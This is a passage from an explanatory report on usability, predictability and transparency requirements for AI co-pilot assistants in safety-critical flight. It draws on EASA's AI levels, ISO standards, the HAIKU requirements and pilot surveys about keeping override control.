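# Usability and Transparency Requirements for AI Co-Pilots in Safety-Critical Flight

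## The cockpit and the AI assistants proposed for it

An AI co-pilot, or assistant, uses artificial intelligence to advise pilots or carry out cockpit tasks, such as finding an alternate airport, handling the radio or taxiing the aircraft. Some also adapt to the situation or the pilot's condition. Researchers have tried AI co-pilots in simulators since the 1990s, and by 2026 aircraft manufacturers and start-ups were developing commercial versions.

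Cockpit equipment has always had to be easy to use. With an assistant that interprets a situation, and perhaps acts on it, the pilot must also be able to predict what it will do, follow what it is doing, judge when to rely on it and learn its limits. Many of these requirements follow from how airline crews already work, because an assistant would take over or supplement jobs that two people now share and check for each other.

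### How two pilots divide the work

Before each flight the captain, who commands the aircraft, decides which of the two pilots will fly it, either for the whole trip or for a part such as the approach and landing. That pilot is called the pilot flying, and the other is the pilot monitoring. According to the reference article *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, the pilot monitoring talks on the radio, reads the checklists, cross-checks actions and watches how the pilot flying manages and controls the aircraft. A first officer may fly while the captain monitors, but the captain stays in command.

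Checklists build the cross-check into routine actions. In the "read and do" method that Austin Peay State University teaches its student pilots, the pilot who is not flying reads out a whole item, such as an engine speed to set. The pilot flying sets it and repeats the value, and the other pilot confirms it before reading the next item.

After an engine failure, for example, once the aircraft is under control, the main danger is that the crew shuts down the wrong engine. The cross-check is meant to prevent this. One pilot names the failed engine and points to its control, and the other compares that with the instruments and agrees aloud before either of them moves anything.

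On 4 February 2015 a TransAsia Airways ATR 72, a twin-engined turboprop, crashed just after take-off from Taipei, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. According to Business & Commercial Aviation (2017), a bad solder joint caused the propeller of engine 2 to feather, meaning its blades turned edge-on to the airflow and stopped producing thrust. The autopilot made the right corrections, but the pilot flying disconnected it and pulled back the power lever of engine 1, the healthy engine. The pilot monitoring called out the correct lever and briefly questioned the action. The airline's 22-line procedure for this failure had no reminder to identify the failed engine, although the engine warning display gave clear cues.

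So the crew had the right information in front of them, and one of the two pilots had noticed the error. Another display of the same facts might have changed little. To help in a case like this, an assistant would have to get a correction across to a pilot who is already acting on a mistaken belief.

The captain also has authority over the choice of checklist. When an El Al aircraft lost an engine after leaving Toronto in 2016, the captain overruled the checklist for engine fire or severe damage and chose a procedure for a milder fault, according to FLYING Magazine's *Checklist Challenge*. The aircraft returned safely. Captains are likely to overrule an AI assistant too, sometimes when its recommendation is correct.

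### How an assistant differs from an autopilot

Autopilots and flight management systems are conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a 2025 paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, notes that such "normal" programs do exactly what their code prescribes as long as their inputs are stable, and that they remain explainable, at least to a software analyst.

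By contrast, developers build a learned model by fitting it to a large set of examples, and its behaviour depends on what those examples contained. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that engineers may therefore be unable to describe such a system's behaviour fully in written requirements, and that the system may be sensitive to changes in the setting where it operates.

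Language models are trained on very large amounts of text. They let a pilot ask questions in ordinary speech, but they can also produce fluent statements that are false. According to the EUROCONTROL paper, the EU's AI Act currently rules them out for safety-critical systems. EASA's documents leave the question open, and the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from 2024, lists language models among the techniques that later guidance will cover.

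In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish assistants from conventional automation by their ability to adapt. In their review, conventional automation executes predefined functions with little awareness of context, while an assistant is designed to anticipate the pilot's needs and adjust to them. The two distinctions only partly overlap, because a system that follows written rules can adapt and a learned model can be fixed.

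"Adapting" has several meanings, most often that the assistant responds to the situation. HARVIS, a European research assistant, compares airspeed, glide slope and aircraft configuration with tolerances taken from expert pilots, and suggests abandoning the landing when the deviations grow too large. Others respond to the pilot's state. FOCUS, for example, pulses the cockpit lighting in a ten-second rhythm to slow a stressed pilot's breathing, and AdaptiveCoPilot changes the form of its guidance according to the pilot's measured workload.

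An assistant can also keep learning while in use. The Cognitive Shadow, a prototype that Causse and colleagues describe, learned from each pilot's decisions to predict whether that pilot would continue an unstable approach or go around, and it flagged new decisions that departed from the pattern. With three pilots in a simulator, the individual models predicted about 89% of decisions. Such a system would fall outside the guidance that EASA published in 2024, which covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval. A frozen assistant may still treat a tired pilot differently from a rested one, but the way it treats each does not change over time.

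### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by what they do and by how much authority the human keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. In the table below, the examples for Levels 1B, 2A and 2B come from its Concept Paper, and the other three are illustrations that fit EASA's definitions.

| Level | What the system does | Pilot's authority | Cockpit example |
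|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Cameras and software that point out nearby traffic |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the pilot's choice between options | Full | Speech recognition that picks up a new radio frequency and suggests it to the pilot |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out predefined tasks under the pilot's direction | Full | Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system |
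| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot for a single-pilot airliner |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with human intervention after an alert | Limited | A system that flies the cruise and alerts a resting pilot if something goes wrong |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | A system that lands the aircraft after its only pilot has collapsed |

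EASA's 2026 paper also lists a Level 0, for systems that process information but have no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision. The scale applies only to AI, so a conventional autopilot has no level, no matter how much of the flying it does.

The assistant begins to carry out tasks itself at Level 2A, and to do so on its own initiative at Level 2B. Boeing's auto-taxi system is an example of 2A. It listens to the taxi clearance from ground control, reads it back and plans a route. The crew confirms the route and activates the system, which then steers, brakes and avoids obstacles while the crew watches. The system does much without further commands, but the division of tasks is fixed in advance.

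At Level 2B the division of tasks can change during the flight. EASA's advisers invented Proxima as an example because they found no compelling Level 2 example outside research. Proxima would use cameras and sensors to detect a high workload or an incapacitated pilot and would adjust its help, taking on navigation, the radio or failure handling. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the system manages speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and does not touch the throttles. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical threshold between Levels 2A and 2B, on the grounds that everything below it resembles the automation pilots already know.

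The boundary is less clear in practice than in the table. The auto-taxi system sends its readback to ground control without waiting for the crew's approval, which is a limited form of 2B authority. The Concept Paper treats 2A as the closest match for this case. Under its general rules, however, applicants should choose the highest level that a system meets, and the higher level when in doubt. The level helps determine which safety objectives a manufacturer has to satisfy.

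At both 2A and 2B the pilot can override every action of the system, which protects against a faulty assistant but not a mistaken pilot. The pilot flying the TransAsia aircraft could also override the autopilot, and did so while it was correcting properly.

### From CASSY to the projects of 2026

Researchers proposed cockpit assistants with some initiative before the technology that now makes them plausible existed. CASSY, the Cognitive Assistant System of the 1990s, followed the progress of the flight, inferred the pilot's intentions and looked for mismatches between the pilot's actions and the demands of the situation. It could then raise an alert, propose a correction or open a dialogue. Its successor CAMA, the Crew Assistant for Military Aircraft, combined separate modules for navigation, communication and threats around one central model of the situation, and could step in early to prevent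 a hazardous manoeuvre. Causse and colleagues report that CAMA improved mission effectiveness and situation awareness in simulation. By 2003 the COGPIT project had gone further with a proposed design that could temporarily take control from a disoriented pilot.

Recent research prototypes are often narrower. HAIKU, an EU project, has tested one cockpit assistant that directs a startled pilot to the right instruments and another that helps a crew choose a new destination when weather closes the planned one. EASA also lists two industry-led European projects, JARVIS from Collins and DARWIN from Honeywell. The evidence behind such prototypes is thin. Causse and colleagues review recent cockpit trials, and those whose size they report involved three to eight pilots each. They also had a part in several of the assistants they describe.

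Commercial products have advanced furthest in general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI for cockpits and found some general aviation products already on the market. The label "AI for aviation" is broad enough to include PlaneDNA, one of the three companies Siff profiles, which digitises maintenance records. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards and help avoid collisions. Merlin Pilot comes closest to a full co-pilot. Its Boston developer, Merlin, aims first at a virtual safety pilot and later at autonomous flight, and Siff lists it among the companies still working on their products.

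The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial has developed FOR-DEC AI to help crews make decisions. It is named after a decision routine that airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The system organises operational information, compares options and points out uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA chose it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries to a competition in September 2026. That makes it a demonstrated system, but being a finalist does not mean it is approved for use in flight, and EASA's general rules for AI were still in draft. The company states that "the pilot remains the decision-maker," which would put the system at Level 1B.

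Airbus is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. An Airbus specialist has since named documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. No cockpit product from the partnership is in service yet. Airbus has separately been testing an automated taxi system, Optimate, since 2024.

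The airline projects described here are therefore all in research, demonstration or planning. EASA's guidance has moved ahead of them. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper that extends to Level 3, including flights on which the human user is remote or absent.

### Workload, safety and smaller crews

Much of the case for assistants is about helping two pilots rather than replacing one. Crews under stress lose track of tasks they know well. Aviation Week's *In An Emergency, Trust But Verify, Part 3* analyses a Transair accident in which an overloaded crew never identified, confirmed and shut down the affected engine. A startled pilot may think poorly for about 20 seconds. Choosing a diversion airport means weighing fuel, weather, runway length and passengers' connections while the crew is busy with other tasks. An assistant could help with any of these problems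 in a two-pilot cockpit, and the auto-taxi system, for example, is designed for a normal crew of two.

Smaller crews are nevertheless a strong commercial motive for developing AI assistants. Large aircraft once carried a navigator, a flight engineer and a radio operator as well as the pilots, until better equipment made those jobs unnecessary. Two proposals would reduce crews further. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, an airliner would have only one pilot for the whole flight. Airbus and Dassault have shown interest in the first proposal, and EASA set up a research project on both, to run from 2022 to 2025. Several research assistants, including the Cognitive Shadow and one version of HARVIS, are intended for single-pilot flight.

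Pilots' unions oppose these plans. They argue that two pilots catch each other's errors, share the workload and make better decisions, and that the second pilot can take over if the first becomes incapacitated. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, similarly describes the monitoring role as catching errors, supporting decisions and handling communication.

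An assistant's requirements depend heavily on which of these settings it is designed for. With two pilots on board, a wrong suggestion still has to pass a human cross-check, but with only one, the assistant may have to do the cross-check itself and challenge the captain, for example when he or she reaches for the wrong lever.

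## How usability standards change when the system adapts

General usability standards also take the setting into account. ISO 9241-11 (2018), part of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) series *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2023. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals, and efficiency relates those results to the resources they use. Satisfaction is how well their physical, mental and emotional responses to the system meet their needs and expectations.

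Under this definition, a product's usability is always relative to particular users, tasks and conditions. A conventional display stays the same when conditions change, but an adaptive assistant changes with them. Pilots who try the assistant in calm cruise may therefore never see how it behaves in an emergency, and their ratings apply only to the behaviour they saw.

### Seven principles and one diversion

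*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-110, 2020) sets out seven principles for designing interactive systems: suitability for the user's tasks, self-descriptiveness, conformity with user expectations, learnability, controllability, robustness against use errors, and user engagement. ISO notes that the document does not cover the specifics of safety-critical systems, collaborative work or AI features, and an AI co-pilot combines all three. ISO plans to add guidance on AI systems, ISO 9241-812, to the same series, but it was still a committee draft in August 2025.

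Suppose weather closes an airliner's destination and the crew presses a button to ask the assistant for alternatives. If the cruise is otherwise quiet, the assistant lists three airports with the fuel, runway and weather for each. If the crew is also dealing with an engine fault and the assistant estimates that the pilots are overloaded, the same button brings up one airport and no figures.

Adaptation most directly affects conformity with user expectations. ISO defines this as users being able to predict the system's behaviour from the context of use and accepted conventions, and its recommendations include consistency. The system's response can vary with context under this definition, but users must be able to recognise the context to predict the response. An autopilot shows its mode on a display, whereas a workload estimate may be based on heart rate and eye movements that the pilots cannot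 see, so the same input can seem to them to produce a different response for no reason.

Learnability depends on the same assumption. ISO wants users to be able to discover functions, explore them and remember what they found. A pilot who tries out the diversion button in quiet conditions learns to expect the list of three airports, then first sees the shorter version in an emergency.

Robustness against use errors also becomes harder to judge. ISO defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected, excluding malfunctions. In the example, the crew expected three airports and got one, and nothing malfunctioned. Strictly, this is a use error, although neither pilot did anything wrong. ISO chose the term to avoid blaming the user, but anyone counting errors in a simulator trial would still have to decide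 how to classify this one.

The other principles do not require identical responses. Suitability for the task even supports the change, because ISO advises against displaying information that interferes with the task. Self-descriptiveness now requires the assistant to indicate that it has shortened the list, and controllability requires a way for the crew to get the other two airports back. User engagement fits the cockpit least well, because it requires an inviting presentation that encourages continued interaction, and a busy pilot usually needs less interaction.

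### What a usability score leaves out

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke wrote in 1986 at Digital Equipment Corporation, is one of the most common ways to put a number on usability. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the formula reverses the even ones:

Score = 2.5 × [sum of (odd items − 1) + sum of (5 − even items)]

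A pilot who has just finished a simulator session might rate the odd items 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, and the even items 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2. The odd items contribute 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 17 points and the even items 3 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 15. The total of 32, multiplied by 2.5, gives a score of 80. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. The researcher Jeff Sauro found an average of about 68 across some 500 studies, so 80 is a good result.

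The sixth statement in the System Usability Scale, "I thought there was too much inconsistency in this system," is the most relevant to an adaptive assistant, but it counts for only a tenth of the score. A pilot who strongly agrees with it and gives the best possible answer to every other statement still produces a score of 90 out of 100.

Other items can produce misleading scores. The ninth measures how confident the user felt, but a pilot who trusts bad advice may feel very confident. The tenth lowers the score if users had to learn a lot before they could start using the system, so an assistant whose limits take a week of training to learn could score worse than one whose limits pilots never discover. The first item, on wanting to use the system frequently, makes little sense for an assistant that only helps in emergencies.

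The scale also has no items on whether the advice was correct or whether the pilot could predict it. Researchers measure workload and trust with separate questionnaires. A high score is still useful, because a clumsy interface can make good advice hard to use, but it is not evidence that pilots will rely on the assistant at the right times.

### Qualities that AI standards add

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a separate standard for the quality of AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059. The first edition, published in June 2023, is still current. It became a European standard in August 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2024). Voting on a draft of the second edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), closed in March 2026. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page on software quality, already refers to a final draft, but the European standards catalogue lists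 the second edition's publication date as July 2027.

It adds five qualities to the general model for software, and the draft keeps them all:

- User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
- Functional adaptability is the degree to which the system can take in information from data or from its own past actions and use it in later predictions.
- Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps giving correct results under any circumstances, including unfamiliar or invalid inputs.
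- Transparency is the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system.
- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm.

The draft adds environmental sustainability. It also includes a warning that AI systems, particularly those using machine learning, do not usually give correct results in all circumstances.

Functional adaptability differs from the others in that more of it is not always better. An adaptive system can reinforce an uncertain choice simply because it made that choice before. For example, a diversion assistant that learned from its own accepted recommendations might come to favour the airports it had already suggested.

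ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* page for prospective buyers states that AI systems do not always produce the same outputs for the same inputs. An early draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), attributes this to continuous learning. A frozen model does not learn in use, but it can still respond differently to the same button because the button is only one of its inputs. The effect on the pilot is much the same, but the problem is easier to fix because the designer can display the other inputs.

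The draft's table of product qualities does not include predictability, so a manufacturer could check an assistant against every entry without finding out whether pilots can tell what it will do.

### Predictable, observable and open to direction

The User Experience Questionnaire, which Bettina Laugwitz, Theo Held and Martin Schrepp published in 2008, includes predictability. Users rate a product on 26 pairs of opposite terms, and their answers form six scales from −3 to +3. The dependability scale averages four of these pairs: unpredictable/predictable, obstructive/supportive, not secure/secure, and fails/meets expectations.

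Averaging can hide a poor rating for predictability, which matters most here. If pilots rate an assistant −2 for predictability and +2 on the other three pairs, its dependability score is +1. The questionnaire's developers would treat that as a positive evaluation because it is above +0.8.

Researchers on human-machine teamwork emphasize predictability more. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed that when people and machines depend on each other, they need observability, predictability and directability. Each must be able to see the relevant parts of the other's state, predict its actions well enough to plan around them, and influence what it does.

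In the diversion example, observability means the crew can see that the assistant has rated their workload as high. Predictability means they know in advance that a high rating will shorten the list. Directability means they can ask for the full list or tell the assistant to put runway length ahead of passengers' connections. An assistant can offer any one of these without the others. For instance, a "high workload" label explains the current display but gives the crew no way to change it.

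The trio has entered European aviation research through SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), which lists it among its standard abbreviations. *Design principles* describes a design method for teams with little experience of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. It also explains that predictability is hard to preserve in a system that learns from feedback, because the system's future behaviour becomes less determinate over time.

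In the 1990s, Charles Billings of NASA drew up principles for cockpit automation after a series of accidents involving the first cockpits with computer screens. He wrote, among other things, that pilots must be able to monitor automated systems, that the systems must be predictable, and that pilots and machines must each have information about the other's intent. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* revisits these principles and warns that some AI systems may violate them.

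### The same words with different meanings

The term "dependability" causes the most confusion. In the User Experience Questionnaire, it refers to the user's impression of the system, and the scale's original German name, *Steuerbarkeit*, means controllability. In engineering, it refers to how consistently the assistant itself performs its function correctly and safely within its stated conditions. An assistant that always picks the nearest airport, even when the runway is too short, is predictable but not dependable. Another might be dependable because it consistently finds the best airport, yet pilots could not predict its choices if they could not anticipate its reasons. Ratings from the questionnaire are therefore better described as perceived predictability and control.

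ISO/IEC 25059 uses "transparency" broadly, to cover information such as training data, test results and logs for buyers, auditors and investigators as well as users. A manufacturer could provide all of this in a document that pilots won't read in flight. In the cockpit, transparency means how far the assistant shows what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and how confident it is. This is close to observability. Explainability is the narrower ability to give usable reasons for a particular output.

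Human factors researchers call a system with high functional adaptability "adaptive" because it changes its own behaviour. They reserve "adaptable" for a system that the user changes, and ISO 9241-110 places such changes under controllability. Directability goes further than intervenability because it lets a pilot change an assistant's priorities before it makes a recommendation, rather than just switch it off.

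### The HAIKU requirements

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL has made the most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into requirements for aviation. He wrote them in advance because he thought AI was developing too quickly for the industry to learn from experience, the way it did after screens replaced dials in the cockpit. His work is part of HAIKU, the EU project that developed the startle and diversion assistants.

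Kirwan began with the kinds of AI assistant likely to appear in aviation, using EASA's levels to describe their authority. He then reviewed about 70 years of human factors research for ideas that AI would challenge, and turned them into questions that a design team could answer with evidence. He combined these with material from EASA's guidance, the EU's AI Act and the method that European air traffic researchers use to assess human performance. Some questions also come from CS 25.1302, EASA's existing rule on cockpit equipment. Kirwan acknowledges that his choice of research was somewhat subjective and drew on his own four decades in the field.

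In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Her work helped shape the requirement that a pilot have enough information to take control safely if the AI gives it up unexpectedly.

The result is 165 requirements in eight areas, and 51 of these requirements also appear in EASA's guidance. The published counts for each area, given below, add up to 167 rather than 165.

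| Area | Requirements | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Users' part in design and in the search for hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | The AI's autonomy, the division of tasks, human oversight |
| Sense-making | 44 | Shared situation awareness, trustworthy information, explanations, emergencies |
| Communication | 21 | Dialogue, speech and gestures |
| Teamworking | 11 | Coordination between the crew and the AI |
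| Errors and failure management | 13 | Detecting the AI's errors and recovering from them |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and new training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

The requirements still cover ordinary usability, such as avoiding cluttered displays. For predictability, the team must state whether the user has a mental model of how the AI performs each task, and whether the AI can explain its current goal and any longer-term strategy. If the AI's autonomy changes during use, the team must determine when and why. It must also establish whether the human, the AI or both control task switching, and whether the human can refuse a task.

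Several questions concern both dependability and trust. The team considers whether the AI can withstand unusual cases and biased data, and whether it gives uncertainty estimates on request. Pilots should have seen examples of wrong advice in simulator training, and they should have enough displays independent of the AI to check the state of the aircraft themselves. Such displays would matter in any cockpit where the assistant both advises the pilot and filters what the pilot sees.

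Much of the sense-making area concerns transparency and explanation. Users should be able to see how the AI understands the situation, what trade-offs it makes, and which data it used and ignored. Explanations should use operational language and offer several levels of detail. The area also covers whether the pilot can keep a strategic overview and stay ahead of events, which a lot of explanation could make harder.

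Few of the questions come with a threshold. A team can answer that pilots have a mental model of the AI, but the questions don't specify how accurate that model must be or how to test it. This makes them easy to use on an early prototype, but someone else has to work out how to measure the answers.

### What the trial use changed

Between December 2023 and January 2025, the design teams of three HAIKU prototypes reviewed the requirements, with each team typically taking a full day. They answered yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and justified their answers.

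The first prototype was a single-pilot version of FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots. It detects startle from breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and uses an eye tracker to compare where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention. If the two differ, it highlights the instrument that needs attention. Five pilots tried it in a first round of simulations. They liked the colour coding but found red too strong, and they did not use the supporting information on a tablet beside them because the emergency left no time.

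The review raised 27 issues for FOCUS and led the team to refine how the display shows whether the assistant is on, add spoken directions such as "vertical speed!", and measure workload. Pilots in the first simulations had also suggested a voice, so the requirements were not the only source of that change. The team also looked at whether the highlighting could interfere with other alerts, whether the pilot might lose the wider picture, and whether to tailor the assistant to individual pilots. Twelve pilots took part in a second round, and the results on the display changes were still being analyzed when Kirwan wrote.

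The second cockpit prototype, COMBI, recommends up to three diversion airports in under a minute, a task that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. Pilots can see which factors it prioritized and change those priorities. The team reported that the review helped them refine the crew's role and how pilots make sense of the recommendations.

The tower prototype, ISA, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway, with a one-line explanation. If the controller does nothing for a short time, ISA implements the new order. Kirwan places it at Level 2A, although treating silence as consent gives it more initiative than that label suggests. For ISA, the review helped with interaction details and error handling, but Kirwan lists specific design changes only for FOCUS.

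Some of the answers were generous. One item covers both whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer is yes, but according to the justification, nobody had taught users to recognise malfunctions, and they were cautious because they knew they were using prototypes, which would not apply to a certified product. Many users added that one serious mistake would permanently destroy their trust.

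The teams found the process useful and "even provocative", and one review identified 27 issues, a substantial number. However, HAIKU supplied both the requirements and the prototypes, and Kirwan reports no comparison with a team that used existing standards alone. Most of the questions on training and organisations also could not be applied to prototypes at this stage. The trial is good evidence that the questions expose gaps in a design, but whether closing those gaps makes flights safer is still unknown.

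### When one property costs another

A team that tried to maximise every property would run into conflicts. ISO accepts this for ordinary products. It gives the example of a smartwatch, whose screen is too small for full descriptions, so the designer relies on users' expectations instead. In a cockpit, the pilot's time is more often the limit than screen space. The compromises below are design options, and each would need a trial with pilots.

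| Conflict | How it arises in the cockpit | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation and consistency | The same request brings three airports in calm flight and one under pressure | Use a few fixed forms of response, and show which one is active |
| Adaptation and learnability | Pilots practise with one behaviour and meet another in an emergency | Include every form of response in training |
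| Explanation and workload | Startled pilots had no time for the information that FOCUS put on a tablet | Give the instruction first, and keep the reasons available for later |
| Transparency and clarity | Showing all the data that the assistant used or ignored clutters the display | Show the deciding factors, with more detail on request |
| Pilot control and speed | Asking for approval takes time, but acting on silence, as ISA does, can catch a busy user unawares | Require approval for safety-critical actions, and allow a veto period for minor ones |
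| Dependability and predictability | The best airport may be one that the crew did not expect | Point out the factor that ruled out the expected choice |
| Ease of use and calibrated trust | Advice that is effortless to accept is also easy to accept unchecked | Show uncertainty, and keep independent instruments in view |
| Personalisation and teamwork | An assistant that suits one pilot's habits may surprise the other | Personalise the presentation but keep the same rules for advice |
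| Adaptation and privacy | Sensors that detect stress may collect data bearing on a pilot's medical fitness to fly | Limit what the system records, and tell pilots what it measures |

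## What pilots say they need from an assistant

No study has yet asked a representative sample of pilots to rank these properties. The evidence comes from small interview studies and prototype trials, a few larger surveys that cover some of the properties, and a position paper from pilots' associations. When two properties conflict, a designer could ask pilots which one they would rather keep.

### Coping when the plan changes

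*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with four experienced pilots, who averaged 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots with a fighter background, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and covered working with other crew members, existing automation and AI in the cockpit. The interviews were not about a particular assistant, but some of the pilots had worked with research prototypes.

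All four pilots were open to AI in principle. Their main worry was that it would not keep up once a flight deviated from its plan. One called flight automation "a dream" as long as everything goes as planned. Another expected that alerts prepared for a mission would no longer fit if the mission changed. Human factors researchers call this "clumsy automation" because it saves work when pilots have little to do and adds work when they are busy. During a diversion, for example, an assistant that missed a change of plan might keep suggesting an airport the crew had already rejected.

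The pilots also wanted the interface to give reasons for a suggestion, especially one that differed from their own view. One said that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to find out what to expect, and asked how an AI could show how good it is. However, the pilots raised such questions of trust less often than their doubts about complex situations. How often they raised a topic is only a rough guide to its importance, and test pilots who have seen prototypes fail may be unusually alert to the problem of complex situations.

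In *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) surveyed 125 active, former and prospective commercial pilots about smaller crews. About 81% rejected the idea. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for leaving one pilot alone during the cruise and 1.59 for a single pilot throughout the flight. Those who would consider leaving one pilot alone during the cruise wanted highly reliable automation, transparent behaviour, support from the ground and clear procedures. Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting of smaller crews, but the correlation was moderate (0.32). Many respondents valued automation as a support but rejected it as a replacement for the second pilot.

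### Keeping the final say

*The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to ranking what pilots say they need. It reports an online survey of 220 pilots, about three-quarters of them airline captains or first officers, conducted between November 2024 and August 2025. The table groups their answers, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

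| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important to be able to override AI and stay informed and engaged? | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Is training on the specific AI system important? | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| Is it important to understand how AI makes decisions? | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks? | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Are you confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions? | 35% | 39% | 27% |
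| Are you confident that AI is safe and reliable? | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Would you trust AI to prevent a mistake without your intervention? | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Would you trust an AI decision as much as a human one? | 17% | 36% | 47% |

The paper's text gives higher figures for several items, including 71% for confidence in safety and reliability, because it adds neutral answers to positive ones. The positive answers alone show that most pilots insist on control over AI, while only a third are confident that it is safe.

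The first question combines overriding the AI with staying informed, so its 93% does not measure the demand for an override alone. Pilots rated each item separately and never had to choose, for example, between a better explanation and a more accurate system. The survey's introduction gave terrain warning systems as an example of simple AI, so some respondents may have had these in mind rather than an assistant that plans a diversion.

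Pilots' associations take a stricter position on control. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) say an AI system should present options and "never a fixed outcome", show how it selected them and state its confidence in each. They say the pilot should choose which option to take, if any, start any action, and be able to override automation that acts on the AI's output. They reject "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, for safety-critical uses.

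These conditions would rule out several designs described earlier. An assistant that shortens its list to one airport when the crew is busy would fail because it no longer presents options, even if that airport is the best one. A Level 2B assistant would also fail, because the pilot does not start every action. HAIKU's COMBI, which offers several airports, comes much closer to meeting them.

The associations also object to regulators promoting trust in AI for its own sake. They want calibrated trust, based on certification, training and an accurate understanding of a system's limits. The associations represent pilots and have an interest in keeping two people in the cockpit, and their paper is a policy statement rather than a poll of their members. However, the survey by Miller and colleagues suggests that many pilots agree with them about control.

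The ability to override an assistant may not satisfy everyone, because the override may come too late. Berlenga (2025) analysed answers from 231 aviation professionals who work with AI or whose work it affects in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, a study for EASA. Not all were pilots, and the respondent profile does not show how many were. One of the eight hypothetical cases they considered was an assistant that sounds a warning and automatically abandons a landing when it judges that the approach has become unsafe, but which the pilot can override.

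Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were 4.63 for comfort, 4.50 for trust and 4.27 for acceptance. Half of those who answered the acceptance question leaned towards accepting the assistant, 34% leaned against it and the rest had no opinion. The objectors most often asked for human oversight, and many asked who would be accountable. Some argued that landing involves more than the criteria for a go-around. One said a pilot might wisely continue after exceeding a limit if there was enough margin to correct the approach. These respondents objected to the assistant starting a go-around even though pilots could cancel it.

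### Understanding the system before the flight

In *Virtual flight deck crew assistance utilizing artificial intelligence methods to interpret NOTAMs* (2024), Dieter, Sprenger and colleagues interviewed ten pilots about a more modest assistant, one that interprets NOTAMs (notices about temporary changes such as construction work at an airport). Nine had experience on the Airbus A320 family, and one was a beginner with two flying hours.

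The pilots thought there were too many notices and saw sorting them as a promising use of AI, but they did not want the system to add to their workload. They also said that existing tools sometimes misjudge which notices are important. An AI sorter would therefore have to be dependable as well as convenient, especially since a pilot may never realize that it has hidden an important notice.

The pilots agreed less about transparency. Several wanted the system to show them what it had decided and why, in a form that didn't require them to recheck everything. One thought transparency mattered only for approval, and that pilots don't need to follow how a system works if it performs well. Yet all ten wanted people to understand what the AI does before it enters the cockpit. Explanations during a flight meet a different need from training beforehand, and a pilot could want the training without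 much explanation in flight.

### Practical requests from a prototype trial

Pilots who try a specific tool tend to make more specific requests. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz at the German Aerospace Centre (DLR), studies a tool that shows possible airports on a map, filters them and ranks them. The ranking gives equal weight to five factors: the runway length left after stopping, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds.

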